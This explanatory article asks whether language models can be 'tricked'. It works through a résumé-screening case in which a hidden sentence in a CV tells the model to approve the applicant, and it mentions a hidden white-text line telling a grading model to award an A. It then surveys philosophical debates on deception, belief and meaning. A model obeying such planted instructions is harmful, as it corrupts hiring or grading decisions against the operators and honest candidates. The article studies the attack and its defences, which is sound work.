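# Can a language model be tricked? The dispute over human words for how AI systems fail

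## What happens when a prompt misleads a language model, and the words used for it

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are trained further to follow instructions and reply as an assistant would. A model's prompt is all the text it receives before it answers, which can include the developer's instructions, the user's message and documents that other people wrote.

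Some prompts lead a model to an output that neither its developer nor its user wanted. People then often say that someone tricked, fooled or hacked the model, or that the model thought something false. Critics say these words are misleading because a language model generates text statistically and has no beliefs or intentions. Defenders reply that ordinary speech already applies many of these words to machines, or that models have enough of the beliefs or intentions that the words require.

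### One CV, step by step

A recruiter uses a system built around a language model to sort job applications. The system instructs the model to score each CV against the job's requirements, then gives it the CV's text. One applicant has added a sentence, invisible to human readers, that tells the model to approve the candidate. The model outputs an approval, and the applicant gets an interview.

The example comes from David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Real applicants do the same. A British recruiter found such a line, addressed to ChatGPT, at the bottom of an application for an engineering job, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprinted New York Times story. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based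 Resume Screening* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment software company hireEZ and found hidden text meant to sway a model in about 1% of them.

The recruiter's software first joins its own instruction and the CV into one text, then cuts that text into tokens. Software for chat models also inserts special tokens to mark where the developer's instructions, the user's message and the assistant's reply begin. These markers are part of the same sequence. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, explains in its programmers' guide *Chat templates* that a chat "is still just a sequence of tokens". The applicant's sentence therefore reaches the model in the same form as the recruiter's instruction, as a dozen tokens among perhaps a thousand. David C argues that nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between the two.

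The model uses this sequence to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*) divided by the sum of exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*) over all tokens *j*. The software then selects one token, either by always taking the most probable one or by drawing one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds the token to the sequence and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this selection rule is separate from what the model has learned, so a single output is only one sample from a range of possible ones.

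Suppose that the recruiter's system asks for one word, "approve" or "reject", and that all other tokens have negligible probability. The numbers below are invented.

| CV | Probability of "approve" without the added sentence | Probability of "approve" with it |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline candidate | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Weak candidate | 0.01 | 0.11 |

In both rows, the sentence multiplies the odds of approval by 12, which raises the approval token's score by about 2.5 relative to the other token's. The borderline candidate's odds change from 4:1 against approval to 3:1 in favour. If the software always takes the most probable token, this candidate is now approved, while the weak candidate is still rejected. If the software draws at random, the weak candidate is approved about 11 times in 100 instead of once.

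In experiments, the effect similarly depends on how close the candidates are in quality. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, added self-promotional text that contained no new qualifications. The text reliably raised an applicant's rank when the résumés were of similar quality and few applicants used it. When quality varied, it helped less on average, though it sometimes lifted a weaker candidate above a stronger one. Because the text praised the applicant rather than commanding the model to approve them, the result applies to the recruiter's case only by analogy.

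Evidence from actual hiring is more limited. One graduate told the New York Times that she got one interview from about 60 applications, then six from about 30 more that included hidden instructions. This is one person's experience, and the two sets of applications also differed in jobs and timing. According to Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, Zhang and colleagues deliberately left open whether the hidden text they found had changed any hiring outcome.

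### What further training adds

A model trained only to predict text continues whatever text it is given. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts such a model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers the implied question in two sentences and stops.

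Further training has several stages. Developers first train the model to predict good responses to example instructions. They then collect human judgments about which of two answers is better and use these to raise the probability of the preferred kind of answer as a whole. Lambert credits this stage with much of the warm, helpful style that users now expect. A later stage rewards answers that a program can check, for example in mathematics.

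Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. The model produces a refusal in a similar way to the approval of the CV. After a request for help with a weapon, for example, it assigns high probability to the opening words of a refusal. Lin warns against picturing this as a filter on top of a neutral core. The further training changes the same internal numbers, or weights, that hold the model's knowledge and skills, though products can also have separate filters.

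The recruiter can give the system an instruction in plain English only because training has made instruction-like text a strong influence on the output. The applicant's sentence in the CV is also instruction-like text, so it can affect the output for the same reason.

### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and errors that nobody provoked

The CV is an example of prompt injection, in which someone puts text in material that a model reads, worded so that the model treats it as an instruction. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines prompt injection as an attack made through untrusted input that is joined to a prompt written by a more trusted party. NIST calls this kind indirect because the applicant only supplies a document and never uses the recruiter's system. In the direct kind, the user types the text.

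A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The recruiter's case is not a jailbreak, because the applicant is not the user and a developer would not train a model to refuse to approve a CV. The two terms are easy to mix up, and the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

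Models also go wrong when nobody is trying to mislead them. Lin mentions an Air Canada chatbot that gave out misinformation, and the US case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which an AI system had generated citations of court decisions that did not exist. The recruiter's model could similarly credit an honest applicant with a degree that isn't in her CV. It would be natural to say "the model thought she had a degree", but "someone tricked the model" would be false on any theory of what models are, because nobody tried to trick it.

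### The same event in two vocabularies

Described in human words, the applicant tricked the model, and the model obeyed because it thought the recruiter wanted this candidate approved.

The input prompt included a sentence from the CV written as an instruction to approve. That sentence raised the probability of the output "approve" from 0.20 to 0.75. The software selected "approve" and put the candidate on the interview list.

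Someone who hears only the human version learns that the applicant acted on purpose and that the result went against the recruiter's interest. They can also guess that a reworded sentence might work. They don't learn about the software that joined the two texts or how likely the attempt was to succeed. They may suppose that the model will be warier next time, as an embarrassed colleague would be. Lin points out that a model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so a correction doesn't affect later conversations unless the product stores it and adds it to later prompts.

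An engineer can check each step of the input-output version, but it gives no reason to call the result a failure. An honest line about ten years' experience also raises the probability of "approve", as it should. Distinguishing it from a misleading one requires stating what the system is for. NIST does this with the term "integrity violation", which applies when an attacker causes a system to perform against its intended objectives and in line with the attacker's. The definition refers to purposes but not to any mental state of the system.

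Technical wording also contains metaphors. In *Prompt Injections into ChatGPT*, a contributor to the linguistics blog Language Log at first took "injection" to mean something done with a needle. Engineers also slip into human words when they explain how models work. The Hugging Face guide warns that a model "may get confused" without the right marker, and David C, who denies that a model understands text as a person does, calls such models "inherently confusable".

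### Two senses of "trick"

To trick someone, in the narrow sense, is to make them believe something false and act on it. The broad sense covers any use of misleading input to make a person, animal or device act against the purpose it serves. The recruiter's case clearly fits the broad sense, because the system is meant to pick out qualified candidates and the hidden sentence made it pick one for another reason.

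Tricking a model in the narrow sense requires giving it a false belief, and when the hidden text is an instruction, that belief is hard to identify. An instruction to approve a candidate asserts nothing, so it cannot be false. The most plausible false belief is that the instruction came from the recruiter. But more than 90% of the injections that Zhang and colleagues found in real résumés contained no instruction, only material such as concealed lists of skills or made-up experience. Made-up experience contains a definite false claim, that the applicant once did a certain job. Whether a model can believe anything depends on one's theory of belief, but if it can, this more common kind of hidden text is the better example of tricking it in the narrow sense.

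Critics usually object that describing the failure in human words is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits to something that is not human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines the term to include such attributions whether or not the system's design or behaviour warrants them. By that definition, "the model thought the recruiter wanted this" is anthropomorphic, but that doesn't show that it is false. "The applicant tricked the model", in the broad sense of "tricked", may not even be anthropomorphic, since a burglar alarm can be tricked in the same sense.

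### The two positions, and three questions

Critics say that human words mislead people about what AI systems are. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender and Nanna Inie deny that these products can "make up" facts or even make "mistakes", and warn that such language hides the limits of "probabilistic automation systems". On this view, a recruiter who hears that the model "thought" something may credit it with common sense it lacks. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* (2026), written for the US privacy organisation EPIC, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji add that the language worsens the harms of generative AI and helps large companies steer the debate about regulation. Nicole Meir announced for the Associated Press that the agency has also advised journalists to avoid wording that gives AI systems human characteristics.

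Some defenders of these words appeal to ordinary usage. People talk of fooling a lock or a sensor without crediting it with a mind, and those responsible for security find the word useful. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, wrote in October 2025 of attackers who try to "trick the agent" (quoted in Willison 2025, *Prompt injection*). Other defenders make the stronger claim that models have some modest form of the mental states these words imply. Freire and colleagues, who are themselves doubtful, report one argument that language models may have communicative intentions in a weak sense. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan takes a middle position in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2023). He finds it natural to use "believes" and "knows" of these systems but asks for caution.

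People in this dispute often confuse three questions that can have different answers. One is whether the words are true, for example whether the recruiter's model held a false belief about who wanted what. That depends on what belief is and on what happens inside the model, not on whether the word is useful or has bad effects.

Another question is whether the words help people predict what a system will do. Freire and colleagues retell the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program. A player predicts the program's next move better by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen than by studying its circuits, and need not decide whether it really wants anything. Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance. The résumé experiments do not yet favour either vocabulary on this question. Baxi and colleagues found that a small push matters most when candidates are nearly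 equal, but a tired human recruiter might behave the same way. A useful test needs prompts to which a person and a model would respond differently.

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that describing AI in human terms in policy can shift attention away from developers and the organisations that deploy their systems. In the recruiter's case, attention would shift away from the firm whose software put an applicant's text into the same prompt as its own instruction. The wording also affects the applicant's reputation. The recruiter in The Star said that some managers see a hidden instruction as a stroke of genius and others as deceitful. Duke University adds that some applicants may have used résumé templates without knowing that they contained hidden text. Saying that such an applicant "tricked" the system would falsely accuse them of deceit, whether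 or not a model can be tricked.

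## Whether being tricked requires a mind

The critics' objection to the word "tricked" has a simple form:

1. To trick something is to give it a false belief.
2. A language model has no beliefs.
3. So nobody can trick a language model.

If the first two claims are true, the third follows. The first is about the word "trick", so anyone can test it without knowing how a language model works. If tricking doesn't always involve a false belief, the argument fails even if models believe nothing.

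### Definitions that require a false belief

Philosophers have written more about "deceive" than about "trick", and their definitions support the critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as deliberately causing a belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", is too broad because a white object that looks red in a certain light would then deceive people. "Deceive" is also a success verb, so a lie that nobody believes has deceived nobody. Dogs and infants can be deceived under the traditional definition if they have beliefs, but it excludes anything that has none.

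The encyclopedia then sets out six rival definitions, all of which describe the victim in terms of belief. Under one, a person can deceive without believing that the claim is false. For example, Michael deceives Gertrude if he convinces her that a bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is, and the bridge is in fact dangerous. Other definitions count keeping someone in a false belief, or making someone lose a true one, as deception. The most permissive does not require intention.

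People can deceive without asserting anything, for example by issuing a command or by wearing a police uniform when they aren't police officers. The hidden instruction in the CV could deceive in the same way, by giving a false impression of who has authority. Some philosophers also hold that a deceiver must cause the false belief through evidence. On their view, Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book that convinces Ben there are vampires in England, but not if he operates on Ben's brain to make him believe it. By the same reasoning, an applicant who broke into the firm's computers and changed the model's weights would have tampered with the model, not tricked it. The hidden instruction is more like the book, because it reaches the model the way every CV does.

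The applicant may also have deceived the recruiter. According to the encyclopedia, a deceiver need not address the person deceived. If the recruiter reads the interview list and believes that this candidate earned a place on it, the applicant has given her a false belief through the model. A critic can therefore accept all three steps of the argument and still call the applicant a deceiver, which matters for fraud laws that require a human victim.

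### Two older warnings from computer science

Computer scientists objected to mental words for programs long before chatbots. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott complained of "wishful mnemonics", names for parts of a program that describe what researchers hope those parts will do. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needed to show, and may mislead people, "most prominently himself" (quoted by Bender and Inie). McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it carried out some part of understanding. According to Ireson-Paine's page about the paper, which has the same title, McDermott admitted to making such mistakes himself.

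The same exercise works for "tricked," although the word describes an event rather than a part of a program. Suppose an engineer may say only that the applicant "G0034'd" the model. She can still show that the applicant wrote the sentence to get approved, that it made approval more likely, and that the firm built the system to select on other grounds. Those facts justify "tricked" in the broad sense, but not in the narrow sense, which also requires showing that the model came to believe something.

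Bender and Inie also apply McDermott's warning to words for failure. They argue that saying a system "ignored" something implies it could have paid attention. "Tricked" might similarly imply that the model could have seen through the trick, but that may mean only that it could have sorted its input correctly. A vending machine that accepts a metal washer as a coin could also have rejected it, just by checking its size and weight.

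Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, worried instead that once speakers adopt human terms, they lose control over "which human connotations we drag into the picture". In the lecture *On anthropomorphism in science* (1985), he argued that any likeness between a person and a thing is negligible beside the differences. He recalled watching a film of a dividing amoeba with about a hundred other scientists. When the last thread between the two halves broke, the whole room sighed with relief, as if two individuals had struggled free of each other.

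Dijkstra's objection doesn't depend on what "trick" means. Even if the word has always had a broad sense that fits machines, listeners may assume that a machine that is "tricked" has other human traits too. Critics would therefore still have a reason to avoid the word if they were wrong that being tricked requires a mind.

Dijkstra also had a more technical objection. In *The fruits of misunderstanding* (1983), he warned that talk of programs "believing" and "knowing" things leads programmers to imagine a program running, when they should prove from its text that it is correct. *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988) illustrates the difference with a puzzle about whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are removed from an 8 by 8 chessboard. Trying out placements is hopelessly slow, but a short proof shows that it can't be done. Every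 domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Dijkstra suggested that university departments fine people for using human terms about programs, charging undergraduates a quarter and faculty five dollars.

The technical complaint has little force against the recruiter's engineer. A proof of correctness needs a formal specification, and nobody has one for "a qualified candidate", so she has to try inputs and look at the outputs. The worry about connotations is still relevant, and critics of generative AI continue to cite the 1985 lecture. *Understanding the Impact of GenAI Requires Understanding the Impact of Anthropomorphic AI* (Cheng, DeVrio and colleagues, 2024) opens with it, and Bender (2025) quotes it in slides for a talk.

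Dijkstra's view is difficult to square with how programmers talk. David Wheeler (2013) cites research suggesting that beginners learn to program successfully only once they grasp that computers follow rules mindlessly. Yet he observes that many good programmers continue to use human terms. Wheeler doesn't give a count, but if he is right, people can use these terms for years without believing that computers have minds.

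### Tricks on things without minds

People talk about tricking software as readily as they talk about tricking locks and sensors. *How to trick an LLM*, a blog post by a teacher, begins by remarking that someone finds a way to trick every new technology. In one of its examples, General Motors ran television advertisements in 2006 telling viewers to search Google for "Pontiac", and Mazda, which had tuned its own pages to that search, drew as many visitors as GM did. The teacher also imagines a student hiding a line in tiny white text that tells a grading model to award an A. The teacher uses the word "trick" while accepting the critics' account of how a language model works.

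"Hack" is an easier case, because people were hacking telephone networks decades ago and nobody thought the networks needed beliefs for that. The security writer Bruce Schneier, whom Willison quotes, compares language models with the phone system, where engineers could separate data from commands. One might still object that the applicant didn't "hack" anything because he only submitted a CV, but that objection is about what he did, not about the model's lack of a mind.

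A critic can answer that all this is figurative. Dijkstra thought "Can machines think?" was no more worth asking than "Can submarines swim?", and perhaps a lock is fooled only in the sense that a submarine swims. But speakers settle such questions by usage, and English speakers use "fly" literally for aeroplanes as well as birds.

Biologists also use "deception" for creatures without beliefs, and they have tried to define it exactly. Female *Photuris* fireflies copy the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that approach. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, hold that any good definition should cover such cases as well as human lies. They propose two conditions for calling something deceptive: it has the function of causing a misinformative state, and it does cause one. Its function is the effect that explains why it exists. The explanation is natural selection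 for the firefly's flash, and a designer's intention for a screwdriver or a sentence typed into a CV.

They leave open what makes a state misinformative, but describe two options. One comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who measures the information that a message *m* carries about a state of the world *q* as log<sub>2</sub>(P(*q*|*m*)/P(*q*)). A message misinforms if it raises the probability of something false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of all applicants are qualified, but 80% of those the system approves are. An approval then carries log<sub>2</sub>(0.8/0.2), or 2 bits, in favour of "qualified". If the hidden sentence gets an unqualified applicant approved, the approval misinforms because it raises the probability that the applicant is qualified.

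The other option is to define misinformative states by purpose. A state is misinformative if the mechanism that produced it is meant to do so only under a certain condition, and that condition doesn't hold. The firm uses its system to output "approve" when a candidate is qualified. An unqualified candidate who adds a sentence to get approved, and succeeds, has therefore deceived the system under this definition, which doesn't refer to belief.

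Artiga and Paternotte can also distinguish tricks from mistakes. A capuchin monkey that wrongly thinks a predator is near may give a false alarm, but it doesn't deceive its group, since such calls exist because they are often accurate. Similarly, a former hiring manager might list "approved candidates for interview" among her past duties. If those words happened to push a model towards approving her, the model would have made an error, but she wouldn't have tricked it.

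Their definition is stricter than everyday speech in one respect. On the purpose-based option, a qualified applicant who hides an instruction and gets approved hasn't deceived the system, because the approval is correct. Most people would probably still say she tricked it, since it approved her for the wrong reason.

This shows that scientists have a use for a sense of "deceive" that doesn't require belief, though it doesn't refute the traditional definition of deceiving a person. People use "trick" at least as loosely in ordinary speech. The critics' first claim is therefore true only in the narrow sense, which requires belief. If they mean that sense throughout, they can conclude only that nobody can trick a language model in the narrow sense, and the applicant may still have tricked it in the broad sense.

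### How little a belief might need

One can hold that tricking always involves a false belief and still deny that the victim needs a mind. The best-known argument for attributing beliefs to simple devices comes from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). McCarthy credited a thermostat with three possible beliefs about the room, that it is too cold, too hot or OK. He admitted that this was partly a provocation, and added that the thermostat has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heating is on. He attributed mental qualities one at a time and refused to treat them as a single concept of mind.

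On this view, anyone who holds a candle under a thermostat gives it a false belief and so tricks it in the narrow sense. The critics' first claim would then be true but would rule out almost nothing.

McCarthy considered it "useful" to describe a machine in mental terms if doing so helps people understand, predict or repair it. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water, but a valve was stuck. The mental terms had helped him distinguish a wrong reading from a broken part.

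The recruiter's engineer can use words like "believed" in the same way. If the model "believed" that the recruiter wrote the hidden sentence, labelling the sentence as the applicant's should change the output. If it "believed" made-up experience, the label will matter less and the firm needs to check employment records. The engineer can compare these explanations without deciding whether the model has real beliefs.

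Under McCarthy's other, more demanding condition, attributing a belief to a machine is "legitimate" when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. A human screener who thought the recruiter wanted a candidate approved would probably give that as her reason and change her decision on learning the truth. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model's outputs follow the same pattern.

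The philosopher Carrie Figdor goes further than McCarthy. In *On the Proper Domain of Psychological Predicates*, Figdor (2017) argues that when scientists write that neurons prefer, plants decide or bacteria communicate linguistically, readers should take them literally by default. She draws a comparison with vision in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, a post about her book *Pieces of Mind*. People first understood vision from their own case, but a mantis shrimp really sees too, with a very different visual system. A literal statement can still be false, and a review of *Pieces of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews stresses that she doesn't claim that neurons actually predict anything, only that "predict" refers to the same kind of action in a neuron as in a child. She limits her argument to living things for now, but says that advances in AI may change this.

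Tricking a person involves changing a belief, and the person may feel foolish afterwards. By Figdor's argument, neither has to be essential to tricking as such, because humans may not be the standard for what "trick" refers to. But she leaves open what psychological verbs refer to, so her theory can't establish that tricking occurs without belief either.

Many readers resist her conclusion. In *Pieces of Mind*, a review of the book, Smortchkova notes that applying psychological words to plants and neurons can look like a category mistake. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor considers the strongest rival to her view, which is that the words refer to something merely behavioural, or somehow thinner, when scientists apply them to nonhumans. She replies that nobody has found a way to separate the two meanings without assuming that humans are the standard. *What do plants and bacteria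 want?* (2020) counters that most such uses only extend senses the words already had, which may be behavioural.

This last objection to Figdor is more useful to defenders of the word "tricked" than her own theory is. If "trick" already had a behavioural sense that covered animals and ticket machines, someone who says that the applicant tricked the model is using the word in an old and ordinary sense. On Figdor's view, the speaker is claiming that the same kind of thing happened to the model as happens to a person who is tricked, and that claim could be false.

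### What a listener may infer from "the model was tricked"

Even when a word has a harmless sense, listeners can draw false conclusions from it. Someone who hears that the recruiter's model "was tricked" might infer any of six things.

| Inference | In the CV case | Does it require a mind in the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone meant to mislead | True if the applicant knew about the sentence | No, only in the applicant |
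| The input misrepresented something | True if the applicant's words pass for the recruiter's, or the experience is made up | No |
| The system acted against its purpose | True if it approved the candidate for something other than qualifications | No |
| It had a view of its own | Depends on what counts as a view | Yes, or at least a belief |
| It would have objected | Only a change of output is testable | Yes, if objecting means minding |
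| It can learn to be wary | False while its weights stay fixed | No |

The top three rows contain most of what "tricked" adds to "made an error", and they are what the firm needs to know. The firm should find out who wrote the sentence, look for similar text in other CVs and recheck recent approvals. A forged banknote misrepresents its value to a ticket machine just as it does to a cashier, and the machine's owner has the same reasons to investigate as the cashier's employer.

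Whatever beliefs are, the applicant did not talk the model out of a rejection, because the model never processed the CV without the added sentence. In the invented figures for the weak candidate, the 0.01 probability of approval without that sentence is for a separate run that an engineer might carry out for comparison. It is not a judgement that the applicant overturned, as one might picture when someone tricks a colleague into approving a weak candidate. Whether the model took the candidate to be qualified during the run that did happen is a different question.

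The claim that the model "would have objected" is partly testable. The engineer can add a note saying that the applicant wrote the hidden sentence and see whether the output changes to "reject". If it does, the model is sensitive to information about where the text came from, which a lock is not. That still falls short of objecting as a person would, because a person also wants not to be used and resents it when they are.

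Software can learn to be wary without having a mind. Some spam filters adjust as users mark new messages as spam. The recruiter's model doesn't adjust because its weights stay fixed. The developer can still train a new version on such attacks, and the firm can strip hidden text from CVs. A manager who expects the model to be more cautious next week is wrong about how the product works, but could make that mistake without thinking it has a mind.

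### When the device talks

People who hear that a burglar fooled a lock don't suppose that the lock had an opinion about him, because they know enough about locks. They know less about language models, whose outputs resemble what a person with opinions would write. In The Christian Science Monitor's *How should we talk about artificial intelligence?* (2023), a language columnist describes trying Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Within three or four exchanges, she forgot that it was a machine and wondered whether she had put it on the defensive. This is one person's report about an old and fairly weak system, but Dijkstra's scientists sighed over amoebae, which produced no language.

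Bender and Inie blame design for part of the effect, citing chat interfaces and systems that use "I" and "me". These features matter for "tricked" in particular because a chat system, unlike a lock, can output a first-person account of its own failure. If the recruiter points out the hidden sentence and asks what went wrong, the system may well output an apology saying that the sentence misled it.

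A listener also has some reason to move from the broad sense to the narrow one. One of McCarthy's criteria for attributing beliefs to machines is that a machine's assertions should be among the beliefs we attribute to it, unless we also attribute to it a goal that involves lying. By that criterion, a model's apology is some evidence that it was misled in the narrow sense. The evidence is weak, because developers train models to reply as a helpful assistant would, and such an assistant apologises whether or not it has correctly identified what went wrong.

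Studies of readers could measure how often people infer from the word "tricked" that a model has a mind, and the answer probably depends on the setting. Brookings accepts that human terms may be harmless in everyday conversation but objects to them in policy. Speakers can also limit the risk by naming an output that anyone can check, as in "The applicant tricked the model into approving him." Saying "The applicant tricked the model into thinking he was qualified" attributes a belief to the model, so the speaker needs a reason to think that language models have beliefs.

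## Whether language models have beliefs and intentions

The second step of the critics' argument is that a language model has no beliefs. Critics usually defend this by pointing to how models learn and produce text. Their opponents accept most of these facts but dispute what follows from them.

### The octopus and the parrot

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that language models cannot understand language because of the way they learn. Their thought experiment reappears in Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). Two people on separate islands talk by telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus listens in and learns the patterns of their messages well enough to imitate one of them. It uses the word "tree" as they do, though it has never seen a tree. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller conclude that the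 octopus cannot understand this message, because it knows only the form of the islanders' language and has no contact with the things the words stand for.

A model that learns from text alone is in the same position as the octopus. If Bender and Koller are right, a false claim of five years as a site engineer can't give the recruiter's model a false belief about the applicant, because the model hasn't learned what "engineer" means.

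Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about the octopus. They ask whether a model could meet each of the conditions that philosophers have proposed for an inner state to represent something. Direct contact matters less than it may seem. A barometer reading represents a coming storm because a fall in air pressure causes both, even though the storm doesn't cause the reading. Similarly, cats cause people to write about them, and that writing shapes the model. A capable reader could also form hypotheses about whatever produced the text, as physicists do about particles they can't see. Many newer models also take in images, so an argument from text alone would not apply to them.

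A year later, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", now critics' best-known phrase. They argued that a language model produces text without any intention to communicate or any model of the world or the reader, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. In their view, readers find the text coherent because people automatically look for a mind behind language.

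But predicting text may require representing what the text is about. A system that has to predict the next word of a physics textbook will do better if it has some grasp of physics. Goldstein and Levinstein add that people also learn a good deal from statistical patterns, and they cite measurements of models' internal states as evidence that such representations exist. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, point out that the parrot argument requires proving a negative. Developers train chat models to produce answers that people prefer, and representing the reader would help a model do that. The training goal leaves open whether a model represents anything beyond text.

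### Words that nobody means

Another argument against belief starts from intentions. If Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window," she may be talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that her intention decides which. They extend this to all language, since any string of letters could have meant something else. They conclude that language models' outputs have no meaning, because the models lack the required intentions. Readers supply an "ersatz meaning", as they would if an ant crawling over sand happened to trace an English sentence.

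According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a speaker can mean one kind of bat without thinking about her intentions, as long as she has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment and one of them leads her to speak. They deny that a model meets this condition, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers for both meanings.

That is true only of the numbers the model starts with. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, explain that a model then adjusts them based on the surrounding words. The numbers for "racket" change in one direction near "tennis" and "serve", and in another near "din" and "banging". A model may therefore have distinct inner states for the two senses, one of which leads to the output. This point does not answer a further argument from Hattiangadi and Schoubye. If a community wrote exactly the same texts as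 English speakers but meant something wildly different by them, training would produce the same model. Its states would then seem to track which words go together, whatever the words are about.

Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack intentions to communicate. Developers train them by scoring particular texts in particular contexts, and nothing ensures that a model consistently favours texts expressing one claim over texts expressing another. But they deny that words need such intentions to have meaning. Someone who intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says "rats" has said something false rather than meaningless. A doctor who texts a nurse "Don't forget the test at 4pm", when he meant to text his child, has still given the nurse an instruction. On their account, words get their meaning from shared history and conventions. Similarly, a chess program's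 output is a move in chess even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

This is the more convincing account of the recruiter's list. The word "approve" has its ordinary meaning on the list, and the recruiter can say that the approval was wrong. But the account doesn't support the claim that the model believed anything, because a critic can accept that the output is meaningful, and even that it is false, and still deny that the model has a mind.

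Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, think that one kind of output is evidence of intentions. Asked to rename a historical figure and describe him, GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", whose life matched that of the French revolutionary Robespierre. Nobody had used the name for him before, so its reference couldn't have come from the training text. They argue that the easiest explanation is that the model intended to use the name for Robespierre. Stone and Stojnić respond by imagining a friend who plays the same game with another revolutionary, Paul Barras, in mind, but misremembers the history and describes Robespierre instead. The description is still about Robespierre. If so, a new name can refer to someone its author didn't have in mind, and the example is weaker evidence of intention than it first appears.

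### Whether a mechanical explanation leaves room for belief

Shanahan warns that as models get better at imitating human language, people become more inclined to see them as human. He recommends that people keep reminding themselves how the models work. Many critics go further and say that once we know a model computes probable next tokens, we don't need to mention beliefs.

Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for this kind of debunking. The mechanical explanation must compete with the one that mentions beliefs, and it must be the better of the two. The first condition is harder to meet than critics assume. A complete account of a human recruiter's neurons would also explain why she approved a candidate, but few people would conclude that she had no beliefs about him. "Predicting the next token" is also not a single simple activity, since continuing "2 + 2 =" requires arithmetic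 and continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" requires logic.

On the second condition, they object that next-token prediction explains every output after the fact but predicts none beforehand. The recruiter's model would have been predicting tokens whether it approved or rejected the candidate. This is a fair objection to the slogan "it's just predicting tokens", but critics can offer the better explanation that text resembling an instruction makes the instructed output more likely. That rule makes predictions without mentioning belief. Attributing a belief to the model has to improve on a rule like this, which is much harder than improving on the slogan.

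Critics also point out that models can succeed at a task but fail at a slight variation of it. A tutor would suspect a pupil of memorising her questions if he did well on her arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this as evidence but warn that failures can have other causes. Models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake comes more from how they take in the word than from how they reason about it.

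Debunking works best on reports of feelings, because the training data contain countless descriptions of experience and a model could produce similar ones without experiencing anything. Grzankowski and colleagues concede this and defend only a "modest inflationism", the view that models may have states such as beliefs and desires, if these require little, but that claims about consciousness need much more caution. They admit that if this undemanding theory of belief is false, a model that satisfies it may not have beliefs. They answer that it would still have a simpler kind of mental state, which they call "F-belief" after the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A critic could accept every fact about F-beliefs and still refuse to call them mental, but that disagreement would mostly be about the word "mental".

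### Thermometers, ELIZA and quasi-beliefs

Dennett's intentional stance suggests a test for beliefs based on behaviour alone. He and Donald Davidson are the best-known defenders of interpretivism, the view that having beliefs and desires means behaving in ways best interpreted by attributing them. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Dennett as holding that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

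The standard objection to interpretivism is that it would count a thermometer as having beliefs. One could predict its reading correctly every time by assuming that it believes the room is at 20 degrees and wants to display the truth. Interpretivists reply that an attribution counts only if it explains the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Anyone who knows that the liquid in the tube expands with heat can already predict the reading, so attributing a belief to the thermometer adds nothing.

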